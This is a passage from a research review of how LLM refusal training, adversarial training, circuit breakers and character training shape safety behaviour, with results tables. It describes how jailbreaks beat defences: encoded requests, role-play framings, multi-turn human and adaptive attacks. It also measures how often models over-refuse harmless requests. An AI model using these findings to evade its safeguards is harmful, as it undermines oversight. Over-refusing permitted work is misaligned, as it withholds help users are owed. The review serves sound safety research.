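| Llama, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
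| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave the lowest attack success in every model, and plain SFT caused the most over-refusal. Reasoning SFT caused less over-refusal than plain SFT in every model, and almost none in Gemma. Gemma wrote out its reasoning for both harmful and harmless prompts, while Llama often skipped it in the examples that Nguyen and colleagues print. This may be why Llama benefited less from reasoning SFT.

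However, the methods did not use the same data. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs a pair of responses for each prompt, so its training set contained 11,179 BeaverTails prompts instead. The ORPO models were therefore trained on more safety data and apparently no ordinary instructions, which could have lowered attack success regardless of the loss function. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning passages, so reasoning SFT also had information that plain SFT lacked. The difference between the two kinds of SFT is still easier to interpret than ORPO's lead, because both kinds used the same prompts.

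The methods also left different weaknesses. Llama trained with SFT gave harmful answers to 65% of role-play attacks. With reasoning SFT, the rate was roughly 10% to 17% across role-play and similar framings. Qwen resisted such framings better but was more vulnerable to encoded requests. Even after ORPO, it answered 18.3% of harmful requests written without vowels. Nguyen and colleagues relate this vulnerability to Qwen's internal structure, though Qwen may just be better at reading encoded text.

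### What changed inside the models

The researchers computed a refusal direction for each trained model from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the one from reasoning SFT. This similarity makes sense because ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss.

The distinct direction from reasoning SFT is harder to interpret because part of the difference could come from a change in output format. A model trained this way often starts by writing its reasoning, whether or not it will refuse. At the end of a harmful prompt, it may therefore be about to write its reasoning, where another model would be about to write "I cannot".

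To find which parts of each model cause refusal, Nguyen and colleagues used *activation patching*. They ran the model on a harmful prompt, replaced the activation of one component with its activation on a harmless prompt, and measured how far the output moved towards compliance:

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}.$$

$L$ is the model's score for the most likely refusal token minus its score for the most likely compliance token. Suppose $L$ is 4 on the harmful prompt and −2 on the harmless one. If patching a component lowers $L$ from 4 to 1, then $\Delta = (-3)/(-6) = 0.5$, so the component accounts for half of the difference. If patching raises $L$ to 5, $\Delta$ is about −0.17, so the component was reducing refusal before it was patched.

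The table summarises the strongest effects. An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel within a layer's attention part.

| Model | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | One attention head that opposes refusal (−0.33) | One MLP that supports refusal (+0.90) | Effects spread across MLPs |
| Gemma | Many components with similar effects | One MLP that opposes refusal (−0.44) and one that supports it (+0.25) | Many components with similar effects |
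| Qwen | MLPs that support refusal | One MLP that opposes refusal (−0.36) | MLPs that support refusal (up to +0.48) |

How a model builds refusal depends on both the training method and the original model. Reasoning SFT led to uneven effects concentrated in MLPs in all three models, whereas after SFT, refusal relied on different kinds of component in Llama than in Qwen. Resampling the prompts mostly left the component rankings unchanged, except in Gemma after SFT and ORPO, where many effects were too similar to rank reliably. Resampling doesn't show whether a second training run would produce the same structure, and the study seems to include only one run for each combination of model and method.

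These structures don't predict robustness very well. Nguyen and colleagues attribute SFT's weakness against role-play and similar attacks to its reliance on attention heads. But the Gemma model trained with SFT spread refusal across many components and still gave harmful answers to roughly 50–60% of such attacks. The Gemma model trained with ORPO had a similar internal structure and resisted every attack in the same test.

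### Steering and three desirable properties

The researchers also steered the trained models towards refusal at the *recognition layers*, where the refusal direction is longest relative to the activations, and at the *execution layers*, where patching has the largest effect. The table shows results at the highest steering strength on 250 WildJailbreak requests and 200 MMLU questions.

| Model and layers | Attack success | MMLU accuracy |
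| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma SFT, recognition | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma SFT, execution | 43.2% → 39.6% | 53.5% → 55.5% |
| Gemma reasoning SFT, recognition | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma reasoning SFT, execution | 38.0% → 32.8% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| Qwen SFT, recognition | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen SFT, execution | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen ORPO, recognition | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |
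| Qwen ORPO, execution | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |

Steering at the recognition layers worked better after either kind of SFT, but not after ORPO in Qwen. In Qwen's SFT model, steering at half the maximum strength reduced attack success to 15.6% with no loss of accuracy. Small differences may not be meaningful, because Qwen's ORPO model scored 49.5% in one setup and 57.0% in the other before any steering. The researchers don't report how steering towards refusal affected harmless prompts, and earlier experiments showed that it can make models refuse those too.

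The Llama models trained with SFT and ORPO scored 0% on MMLU at half the maximum strength. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the models had probably stopped producing valid answers.

Steering away from refusal partly corrected over-refusal. In the Gemma model trained with ORPO, it lowered over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. Steering a single attention head didn't help in Gemma and made Llama incoherent. But Llama sometimes repeated the question even at a steering strength of zero, so the implementation may be at fault.

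Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method achieved three desirable properties together:

- refusal that doesn't depend on a few components
- safety that developers can strengthen without reducing general ability
- behaviour that developers can correct with small, local edits.

They call this a trilemma, but their results don't show that the three properties conflict. They tested three methods on models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, but not the combination of reasoning and preference training.

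### How far does training move existing structures?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, compared SFT and DPO on two other behaviours, sycophancy and repetition (getting stuck in a loop). In Llama-3.1-8B, they selected the MLP units that best predicted each behaviour, 92 for sycophancy and 26 for repetition. They then found the few directions along which the activity of these units varied most, and compared these directions before and after training:

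$$S = \frac{1}{r}\,\|U_0^\top U_t\|_F^2.$$

The columns of $U_0$ and $U_t$ are the $r$ directions before and after training. $S$ is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if their spaces are perpendicular.

The average overlap was 0.939 after DPO, with a mean angle of about 8 degrees, and 0.745 after SFT, with a mean angle of 25 degrees. Applying DPO after SFT did not restore the structure. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the structure behind a behaviour, while reward-based training mostly changes how the model uses it.

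DPO may have moved the structure less because it changed the behaviour less. The researchers trained some models to be more sycophantic and others less. After SFT, the two versions scored 0.89 and 0.44 on the first of two behavioural measures. After DPO, they scored 0.37 and 0.34, so the direction of training made little difference. A fairer comparison would use SFT and DPO models whose behaviour had changed by similar amounts.

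The controlled experiments also used only DPO for reward-based training, so they don't show what reinforcement learning on newly generated responses would do. They didn't measure refusal either. ORPO might behave more like SFT than DPO, since it includes the SFT loss and has no term that keeps the trained model close to the starting one.

### How harmless words come to trigger refusal

A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains harmless parts, such as "can you help me" and "create a video". Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that training on refusals makes the model associate these parts with refusal too. They call such parts *refusal triggers*.

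To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep the rest. They then took a Llama 3 model whose refusals had already been removed and trained it with SFT on a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary instructions. This raised its refusal rate on the cleaned requests from 3.6% to 71.4%. The rate fell to 45.4% when GPT-4o rewrote the cleaned requests to be much less like the originals. In a Llama 2 model, activations for the harmless prompts it refused were also closer to those for the triggers than activations for the harmless prompts it answered.

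To fix this, they trained the model to answer the cleaned requests. They compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, using both SFT and RLVR. Their RLVR setup rewards responses according to a rule about harm and includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities.

| Llama 3 result | Before | SFT, Alpaca | SFT, cleaned requests | RLVR, Alpaca | RLVR, cleaned requests |
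| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Difficult harmless prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 9.7% |

The cleaned requests substantially reduced over-refusal but also reduced safety somewhat. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the original level, but after SFT every refusal rate for Llama 3 remained above that level.

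The table also shows how much the training method matters when the data are the same. With Alpaca, SFT made the model refuse almost all mathematics problems, while RLVR made it refuse none. One plausible reason is that RLVR trains on the model's own responses, which creates little pressure to change answers that already earn a reward. The KL penalty would also discourage unnecessary changes. Yet both methods made the model refuse nearly all of the difficult harmless prompts.

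Refusal triggers may also explain the high over-refusal after SFT in the three-method comparison. The training data for those models included 16,000 Alpaca instructions, but probably few of these were worded like the harmful requests, as XSTest prompts are. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) applies a similar remedy to reasoning models, pairing harmful requests with harmless ones that reverse their intention.

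The remedy for shallow alignment can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2 on replies that open affirmatively and then refuse. With Alpaca as the harmless data, the success rate on HEx-PHI of attacks that supply the start of a reply fell from 62.4% to 3.3%. However, refusal of the difficult harmless prompts rose from 4.9% to 99.9%. With the cleaned requests instead of Alpaca, attack success after training was 5.8% and refusal of the difficult harmless prompts was 55.3%.

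### Does reasoning about safety help?

Reasoning-based training aims to make a model refuse based on its judgement of the request rather than on the request's wording. The best-known version is OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, which *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes as training a model to recall safety specifications and reason over them before it answers.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied a version of deliberative alignment with separate teacher and student models. The teacher, a reasoning model, receives a request and the relevant safety policy, then writes its reasoning and a response. The researchers remove the policy from these examples, filter them with a reward model and train the student on the rest, so the student has to learn the policy instead of reading it. Reinforcement learning often follows.

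The student models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers gave safer responses but did not always produce safer students. The smallest teacher, with 1.5 billion parameters, reduced the general ability of the 14-billion-parameter student by 48% to 57%.

The students were also inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request, the students gave safe responses more than half the time to many requests they had answered unsafely. The unsafe responses were closer to what the student would have written before safety training, both in token probabilities and in activations. Choosing the response whose activations were least similar to those of the original model cut attack success by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. It also lowered scores by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on MMLU.

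The researchers interpret this as unsafe behaviour surviving from the original model, which fits the elicitation view of post-training. A simpler possibility is that the method mainly selects refusals, because any refusal would differ from the original model's normal output if that model usually complied. Tests of mathematics and general knowledge would not measure how many harmless but sensitive requests the method made the students refuse.

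Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, question whether reasoning contributes much to the decision to refuse. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A linear classifier given each model's activation at the first token of its reasoning predicted, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, whether the model would finally refuse. The text of that token was almost useless for predicting this. The signal rose sharply near the end of the prompt, much as in the earlier work that located refusal at the template tokens.

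A model's decision to refuse may be predictable early because the request is easy to judge, even if the reasoning is useful. Ri and colleagues therefore cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and sampled several final responses, which nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Where the reasoning appeared to change direction, 71% to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. Compared with no reasoning, full reasoning made three of the models comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS refuse more of both.

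Extra safety training mostly led to the same tradeoff between harmful answers and over-refusal. On a deliberately difficult set of harmful requests, a method called ThinkSafe reduced Qwen's rate of harmful answers from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another method, STAR-1, had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS, reducing over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8% but raising the rate of harmful answers from 26.5% to 71.7%.

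These results seem to conflict with those of Nguyen and colleagues, whose reasoning SFT models usually did better than plain SFT models on both measures. But Nguyen and colleagues started from base models and compared two ways of teaching refusal, whereas Ri and colleagues added safety training to models already trained to reason. Reasoning passages may work better than bare refusals when a model is first learning to refuse, even if later reasoning rarely changes the decision. Reasoning can also lead to the wrong decision, as when Llama, after reasoning SFT, classified a request for coded political misinformation as harmless creative writing and then wrote the misinformation.

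Ri and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might use their reasoning differently. Their largest had 20 billion parameters.

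## Can training make refusal and the assistant persona harder to dislodge?

SFT, ORPO and the reasoning-based methods train a model on examples that researchers prepare in advance, so they don't train it against the attacks that work best on it. Adversarial training targets these attacks. It searches for prompts, or changes to activations, that make the current model fail, trains the model to correct those failures, and then repeats the search on the corrected model.

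### Training against a changing pool of attacks

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), introduced in 2024 with the HarmBench benchmark, runs this loop on prompts. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a pretrained Mistral-7B through 500 steps of R2D2. They kept a pool of 180 harmful test cases with attack text attached. At each step, an automated search (GCG) improved the attack text of eight cases against the current model, and the model then trained on ordinary conversations and attacks from the pool. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool.

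The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}.$$

The clean part is the SFT loss on ordinary conversations. The "toward" part raises the probability of a fixed refusal after an attack. The "away" part adds a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ for each token of a harmful answer, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. The penalty is 2.30 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.11 when $p$ is 0.1. It is zero when $p$ is below about 0.007, so training stops lowering the probability of tokens that the model almost never writes.

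For comparison, Lan and colleagues trained the same base model for 500 steps on the ordinary conversations alone. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the models refused harmless XSTest prompts. The replayed attacks came from one fixed checkpoint, while the adaptive ones targeted each R2D2 checkpoint separately.

| Step | R2D2: replayed GCG | R2D2: adaptive GCG | R2D2: adaptive AutoDAN | R2D2: harmless prompts refused | SFT: replayed GCG | SFT: harmless prompts refused |
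| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50.5% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0% | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 57.0% | 8.0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 58.8% | 7.6% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 27.0% | 22.8% | 57.8% | 7.6% |

The perfect scores at steps 50 and 100 mean little, because the model also refused every harmless prompt. SFT and ORPO can also cause over-refusal, but not to this extent. At step 50, annotators rated none of the model's replies to 60 other harmless prompts as partly or fully helpful. By step 500, they rated 86.7% at least partly helpful and 25.0% fully helpful, compared with 100% and 21.7% for the SFT model.

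The model may be at its worst at step 250, when it still refused two thirds of the harmless XSTest prompts but the adaptive GCG attack succeeded 41.5% of the time. Refusing more harmless prompts evidently doesn't guarantee protection against attacks. The final model did better than the SFT model against replayed attacks, but nobody ran the adaptive attacks on the SFT model, so we can't tell whether the final model would do better against those too.

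An earlier R2D2 model also resisted mainly the kind of attack it had trained on. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, compared it with Mistral-7B-Instruct. GCG, the attack used in R2D2 training, succeeded 7.8% of the time against the R2D2 model and 88.7% against Mistral. PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request, succeeded 59.9% of the time against the R2D2 model and 69.5% against Mistral. The R2D2 model also scored lower than Mistral on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability (6.00 out of 10, compared with 7.60). The two models had different earlier training, so R2D2 may not explain all of these differences.

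### What changed inside the model

At each checkpoint, Lan and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions at many layers and at the last five token positions. They rejected any direction whose ablation changed the model's output on harmless prompts by a KL divergence above 0.10. They scored the rest by how close adding the direction brought harmless prompts to the average harmful activation, and how close removing it brought harmful prompts to the average harmless one.

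In the R2D2 model, the best direction was in layer 23 or 24 up to step 100, but by step 250 it was in layer 0, the first layer. Adding it also controlled refusal much less effectively by then, and the score for doing so fell from about 0.97 to 0.20. In the SFT model, the best direction was in an early layer by step 50.

This change of layer depends on the selection rule. Directions in late layers can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones after step 100, but ablating them may disturb ordinary answers too much to pass the rule's test. The refusal mechanism as a whole may therefore not have moved to the first layer.

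To check whether refusal had spread into more dimensions, Lan and colleagues stacked all the candidate directions, before scaling them to unit length, as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much of the candidates' length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The *effective rank* is

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

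The measure is 1 if all the candidates lie along one line and 2 if they split equally between two perpendicular directions. A 95% to 5% split gives about 1.22. The measured value stayed near 1.24 throughout R2D2 training, so refusal did not seem to gain new dimensions.

However, this measure could easily miss them. Activation vectors tend to be longer in later layers, so the late-layer candidates probably dominate the matrix. Candidates from neighbouring layers are likely to be similar because they share the residual stream. A difference in means also gives only one direction per layer and position, and Wollschläger and colleagues had to use optimisation to find a whole cone.

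The researchers also measured rotation, using *principal angles* between the three main directions at each checkpoint and at an early reference checkpoint. If the columns of $Q_0$ and $Q_t$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the angles are

$$\theta_i = \cos^{-1}\sigma_i\big(Q_0^\top Q_t\big).$$

For two lines, this is the ordinary angle between them. For a flat floor and a 30-degree ramp, the angles are 0 and 30 degrees, because the two planes share a line.

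At step 500, the largest angle was 42.6 degrees for R2D2 and 53.3 degrees for SFT. The SFT model had rotated more but was less robust, so a large rotation is not enough to make refusal robust. The exact angles may not mean much, though, because the first direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length in both models, so noise could easily change the other two directions.

Removing the best direction from an ordinary chat model usually stops it from refusing, but in the R2D2 model at step 500, it reduced the success rate of replayed attacks from 25.0% to 0.3% and raised refusal of harmless prompts from 22.8% to 36.4%. Removing the three main directions at that layer stopped all the replayed attacks, but the model then refused 96.8% of harmless prompts. One explanation is that these early directions carry information the model needs in order to answer at all.

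### Did the region get larger?

On the simplest account, robust training enlarges the region of requests that the model classifies as harmful, so an attack has to move a request further to get it outside that region. If the boundary is flat, training could do this by lowering the threshold on the refusal direction. This would leave the effective rank unchanged, but the model would also classify harmless requests with moderate projections onto that direction as harmful.

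The early R2D2 checkpoints resemble an extreme version of this, since the model refused everything in the tests. With later training, the model became more useful and more vulnerable at the same time. If that training had moved only harmless requests out of the refusal region, attack success would have stayed low as over-refusal fell. Robust training in this experiment therefore did not simply produce a larger refusal region around harmful requests.

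The experiment measured the region's effective rank, not its size directly. Effective rank counts directions, and a region can grow without adding any. Lan and colleagues studied only one base model, with one random seed and one run per method, and did not test human or multi-turn attacks. Another model or a longer run might behave differently.

### Disturbing activations instead of prompts

Searching for attack text during training is slow. Latent adversarial training (LAT) skips the text and adds a disturbance $\epsilon$ of strength $\lambda$ directly to the activations at one layer:

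$$h' = h + \lambda\,\frac{\epsilon}{\|\epsilon\|}.$$

The training alternates between choosing a disturbance $\epsilon$ that makes the model comply with a harmful request and adjusting the weights so that the model refuses despite it. In targeted LAT, a search finds the disturbance that makes one particular harmful reply most likely. ReFAT, another version, uses the difference in means to suppress the refusal direction, so it needs no search.

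In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that these versions expose the model to too few kinds of failure. The disturbances they use mostly produce direct compliance, whereas a real jailbreak may also lead the model to answer through role-play, in code or in another language.

Their method learns 64 disturbances together and needs no target reply. It adds each one at layer 10 and measures the average shift that results at layer 20 across several harmful requests. The 64 shifts form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the method adjusts the disturbances to maximise its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values:

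$$\|C\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(C).$$

Two shifts of length 3 together have a nuclear norm of $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ if they point the same way and 6 if they are perpendicular. The objective therefore rewards shifts that are strong and that differ in direction. The model then trains to refuse harmful requests under all the disturbances, while a KL penalty keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

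The table gives StrongREJECT scores averaged over seven attacks. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how useful the harmful content is, so they aren't attack success rates. The over-refusal rates come from OR-Bench, a set of harmless but sensitive prompts.

| Model | Harm score: original | Targeted LAT | Target-free LAT | Over-refusal: original | Targeted LAT | Target-free LAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
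| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

Target-free training had the lowest average harm score in every model, but it at least roughly doubled over-refusal compared with the original models. In Llama, about two thirds of its advantage over targeted LAT came from one attack that disguises requests as code. This fits the argument about variety, because some of the learned disturbances made the model answer in code during training.

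Disturbances need more than variety to elicit harmful outputs reliably. In one trace of the search, the 64 disturbances started as random perpendicular directions, the most varied set possible, but only 17% of the resulting outputs were harmful. After nine updates, the shifts they caused were somewhat less varied, and 67% of the outputs were harmful. In Qwen, raising the disturbance strength $\lambda$ from 5 to 15 made the trained model more robust, but raising it further increased over-refusal and slightly reduced robustness.

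Chen and colleagues also trained four versions of Qwen: one with no disturbance, one with a single targeted disturbance, one with a set of 512 disturbances, and one with the 64 most dissimilar from that set. The version trained without disturbances learned the training refusals fastest but was the least robust. Training with one disturbance made the model more robust, and training with 64 worked as well as with all 512.

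They conclude that variety matters more than number. The experiment shows that the other 448 disturbances added little, but it did not test 64 similar disturbances, so it can't show whether variety or number explains the improvement from one to 64. They also acknowledge that adding vectors tests only movement in straight lines away from an activation, while real jailbreaks may follow curved paths.

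### Disrupting harmful states

LAT still teaches a model to refuse. Zou and colleagues' *circuit breakers* instead try to stop a harmful answer after the refusal mechanism has failed. They fine-tune a copy of the model on two sets of text, one of harmful replies and the other of ordinary conversations and, for Llama, refusals. At each step, the frozen original and the copy read the same text, and the loss compares their activations:

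$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\big[\cos\big(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{new}}(x_s)\big)\big]_+ + c_r\,\big\|h_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\big\|.$$

Here $x_s$ is harmful text and $x_r$ is text on which the model should stay the same. The weight $c_s$ starts high and falls by half during training, while $c_r$ starts at zero and rises until the two are equal.

If the original activation for a harmful text is (3, 4), an identical activation in the copy has a cosine similarity of 1 with it. Moving the copy's activation to (4, −3) reduces the cosine to zero and removes the penalty. The loss therefore pushes the activation away from its harmful state but doesn't specify what the model should do next, and the model often produces gibberish.

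In Llama-3-8B, this reduced the rate of harmful answers from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over unmodified requests and nine single-turn attacks. In Mistral-7B, the average rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for the R2D2 model. Conversational ability hardly changed in either model.

Later researchers tested circuit breakers against other attacks. Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced testers to talk to the models (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, 2024). Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues used an automated multi-turn attack (*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, 2025), and *D-Judge* (2026) reports results for five others. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the defence itself (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025).

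| Test of circuit breakers | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| Zou and colleagues: mostly single-turn attacks, average | 3.8% |
| Li and colleagues: best result of six automated attacks on each request | 8.3% |
| *D-Judge*: five multi-turn attacks, average | 17.0% |
| Li and colleagues: human testers | 51.7% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues: one automated multi-turn attack | 54.2% |
| Nasr and colleagues: attacker trained against the defence | 100% |

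These tests used different requests and counted success differently, so small differences between the rows don't mean much. Circuit breakers still gave some protection against the attacks in *D-Judge*, which succeeded 45.6% of the time on ordinary Llama-3-8B. But the low attack success rates in the original tests did not predict how well the defence would work against human or adaptive attackers.

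Human testers also succeeded far more often than automated attacks against a model trained with LAT, on 75.4% of requests compared with 10.0%. Across all the defences, more than 90% of their successful conversations needed more than one turn. The human tests differed from the automated ones in both the attacker and the number of turns, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Testers noticed that circuit breakers could disrupt legitimate conversations about a sensitive topic, and that they had to start again once the model produced gibberish. The standard tests of conversational ability did not reveal this problem.

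Bullwinkel and colleagues found a likely reason for the failures in long conversations. They trained a classifier on the circuit-breaker model's activations to separate harmful from harmless single-turn replies, which it did with 99.9% accuracy. They then gave the model the final harmful reply from each of five successful attacks, preceded by different amounts of the earlier conversation. The classifier usually labelled fewer tokens of the same reply as harmful when more of the conversation was included. When the full conversation was included, it labelled most of the reply as harmless.

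This would explain why the circuit breaker did not activate. It had learned to disrupt the activations that harmful text produces in single-turn examples, but the same text produced different activations after the earlier conversation. Hiding the model's earlier replies would help show which part of the conversation matters, but the main finding suggests that a defence needs to be trained on the activations that harmful text produces in whole conversations.

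Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which beat most of them more than 90% of the time. They argue that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that only optimising attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and then only to the kinds of attack used. Circuit breakers train on harmful replies instead of attack prompts, but those replies are also a fixed set, and an attacker can look for harmful states that the set doesn't cover.

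R2D2 optimises attacks during training but was still vulnerable to adaptive GCG, possibly because its training attacks were weak. At every training step, eight cases received five search steps each, or about 111 search steps per place in the pool over the whole run. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG normally takes 500 steps to optimise one attack. A stronger search during training might help, but it would require more compute and could increase over-refusal.

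### Training a character into the weights

Activation capping holds the assistant persona in place by changing activations while a model runs, whereas character training changes the model's weights to try to make a persona its default. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first open version of character training and tested it by training 11 characters into each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The characters included a loving one, a sarcastic one and a deliberately misaligned one.

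The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each character, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". A larger model with these statements in its prompt wrote responses in character, and DPO trained the smaller model to prefer these responses to its own. In the second stage, the smaller model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was then trained on them with SFT. This added details to the character that the original statements didn't contain.

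The researchers tested how firmly the models held their characters by adding instructions to drop any role-play and respond naturally. They then used a classifier to predict the character from each response. Models given a character only through a system prompt often went back to the usual assistant manner. Steering worked well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, while character training was the most reliable on average.

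In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in the usual assistant manner, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when every identification is correct.

| Model | DPO stage only | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

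The second stage made the models less likely to copy the manner of the previous reply. This is relevant to persona drift, but the test measured whether a new character would revert to the ordinary assistant, which is the reverse of the ordinary assistant drifting into another character. The test also covered only one follow-up turn.

The same method can train in a misaligned character, so a stable character isn't necessarily safe. Even the loving character could cause problems, because its description includes validating people's feelings, and adding a "loving" vector to Claude made it encourage a user's delusion. Maiya and colleagues found that a character based on human flourishing, which tells people hard truths, focused more on ethics and less on sycophancy. For a distressed user, which character the model has may matter as much as how firmly it holds it.

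### Preventing unwanted changes during fine-tuning

Persona vectors can also protect a character. In *preventative steering*, developers add the vector for an unwanted trait while they fine-tune the model, then remove it afterwards. Lambert explains that this makes the model less likely to learn the trait, because with the vector added, the weights don't need to change in that direction to fit the data.

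For example, suppose a model's projection on a sycophancy vector is 1, and its new training data contains flattering replies that require a projection of 4. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until the projection reached 4. If the developers add 3 units of the vector during training, the model can fit the replies without that change to its weights. When they remove the added vector, the projection returns to 1.

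LAT also adds vectors during training, but it trains the model to behave well despite them. In preventative steering, the vector accounts for unwanted behaviour in the data, so the model doesn't have to learn it. Preventative steering is meant to protect the model's persona from later training and does not directly address a user who pushes the model away from that persona in conversation.

The method also relies on the vector keeping roughly the same meaning while training changes the weights. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which used persona vectors to map traits in open-weight models, does not settle whether such a map still holds after fine-tuning. Developers may therefore need to recompute the vector during a long training run.

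### Training on whole conversations

The failures of circuit breakers suggest that safety training should include long conversations, but a single label for the whole conversation gives little information about where the model went wrong. If the model gives harmful help at the end of a ten-turn exchange, the important mistake may have been a concession at turn six. Penalising all ten replies equally would also discourage the good ones.

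*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) estimates how much each turn in a conversation contributes to a successful attack. The estimates are mainly used to train a stronger attacker, but they can also produce preference data for a defence, with better and worse replies at particular turns. The paper leaves the balance between safety and helpfulness in long conversations to future work. That balance matters because a model could learn to avoid risky concessions by ending any conversation that touches on a sensitive subject.

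### Emotional dialogue remains untested

The tests reported for R2D2, target-free LAT and circuit breakers measured responses to harmful requests, and those for open character training measured whether a model stayed in character when told to drop it. None of these tests used conversations with distressed users. *Not All Turns Matter* is also about jailbreaks. A model could do well on all of these tests and still encourage a user's isolation.

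The closest evidence comes from training aimed at emotional behaviour. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies, which made it much calmer, but they did not test whether this changed its resistance to jailbreaks. To find out whether one kind of training can make a model both calmer and harder to jailbreak, researchers would need to test the same trained model with adaptive attacks and long emotional conversations, and score its advice as well as its refusals and tone.

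## What do later fine-tuning and compression do to refusal?

Preventative steering protects a model's character while its developer fine-tunes it. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it further, for example by fine-tuning it on mathematics or by storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Such changes can weaken refusal even if the user has no interest in harmful content and the training data contains none.

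### Training on mathematics and code

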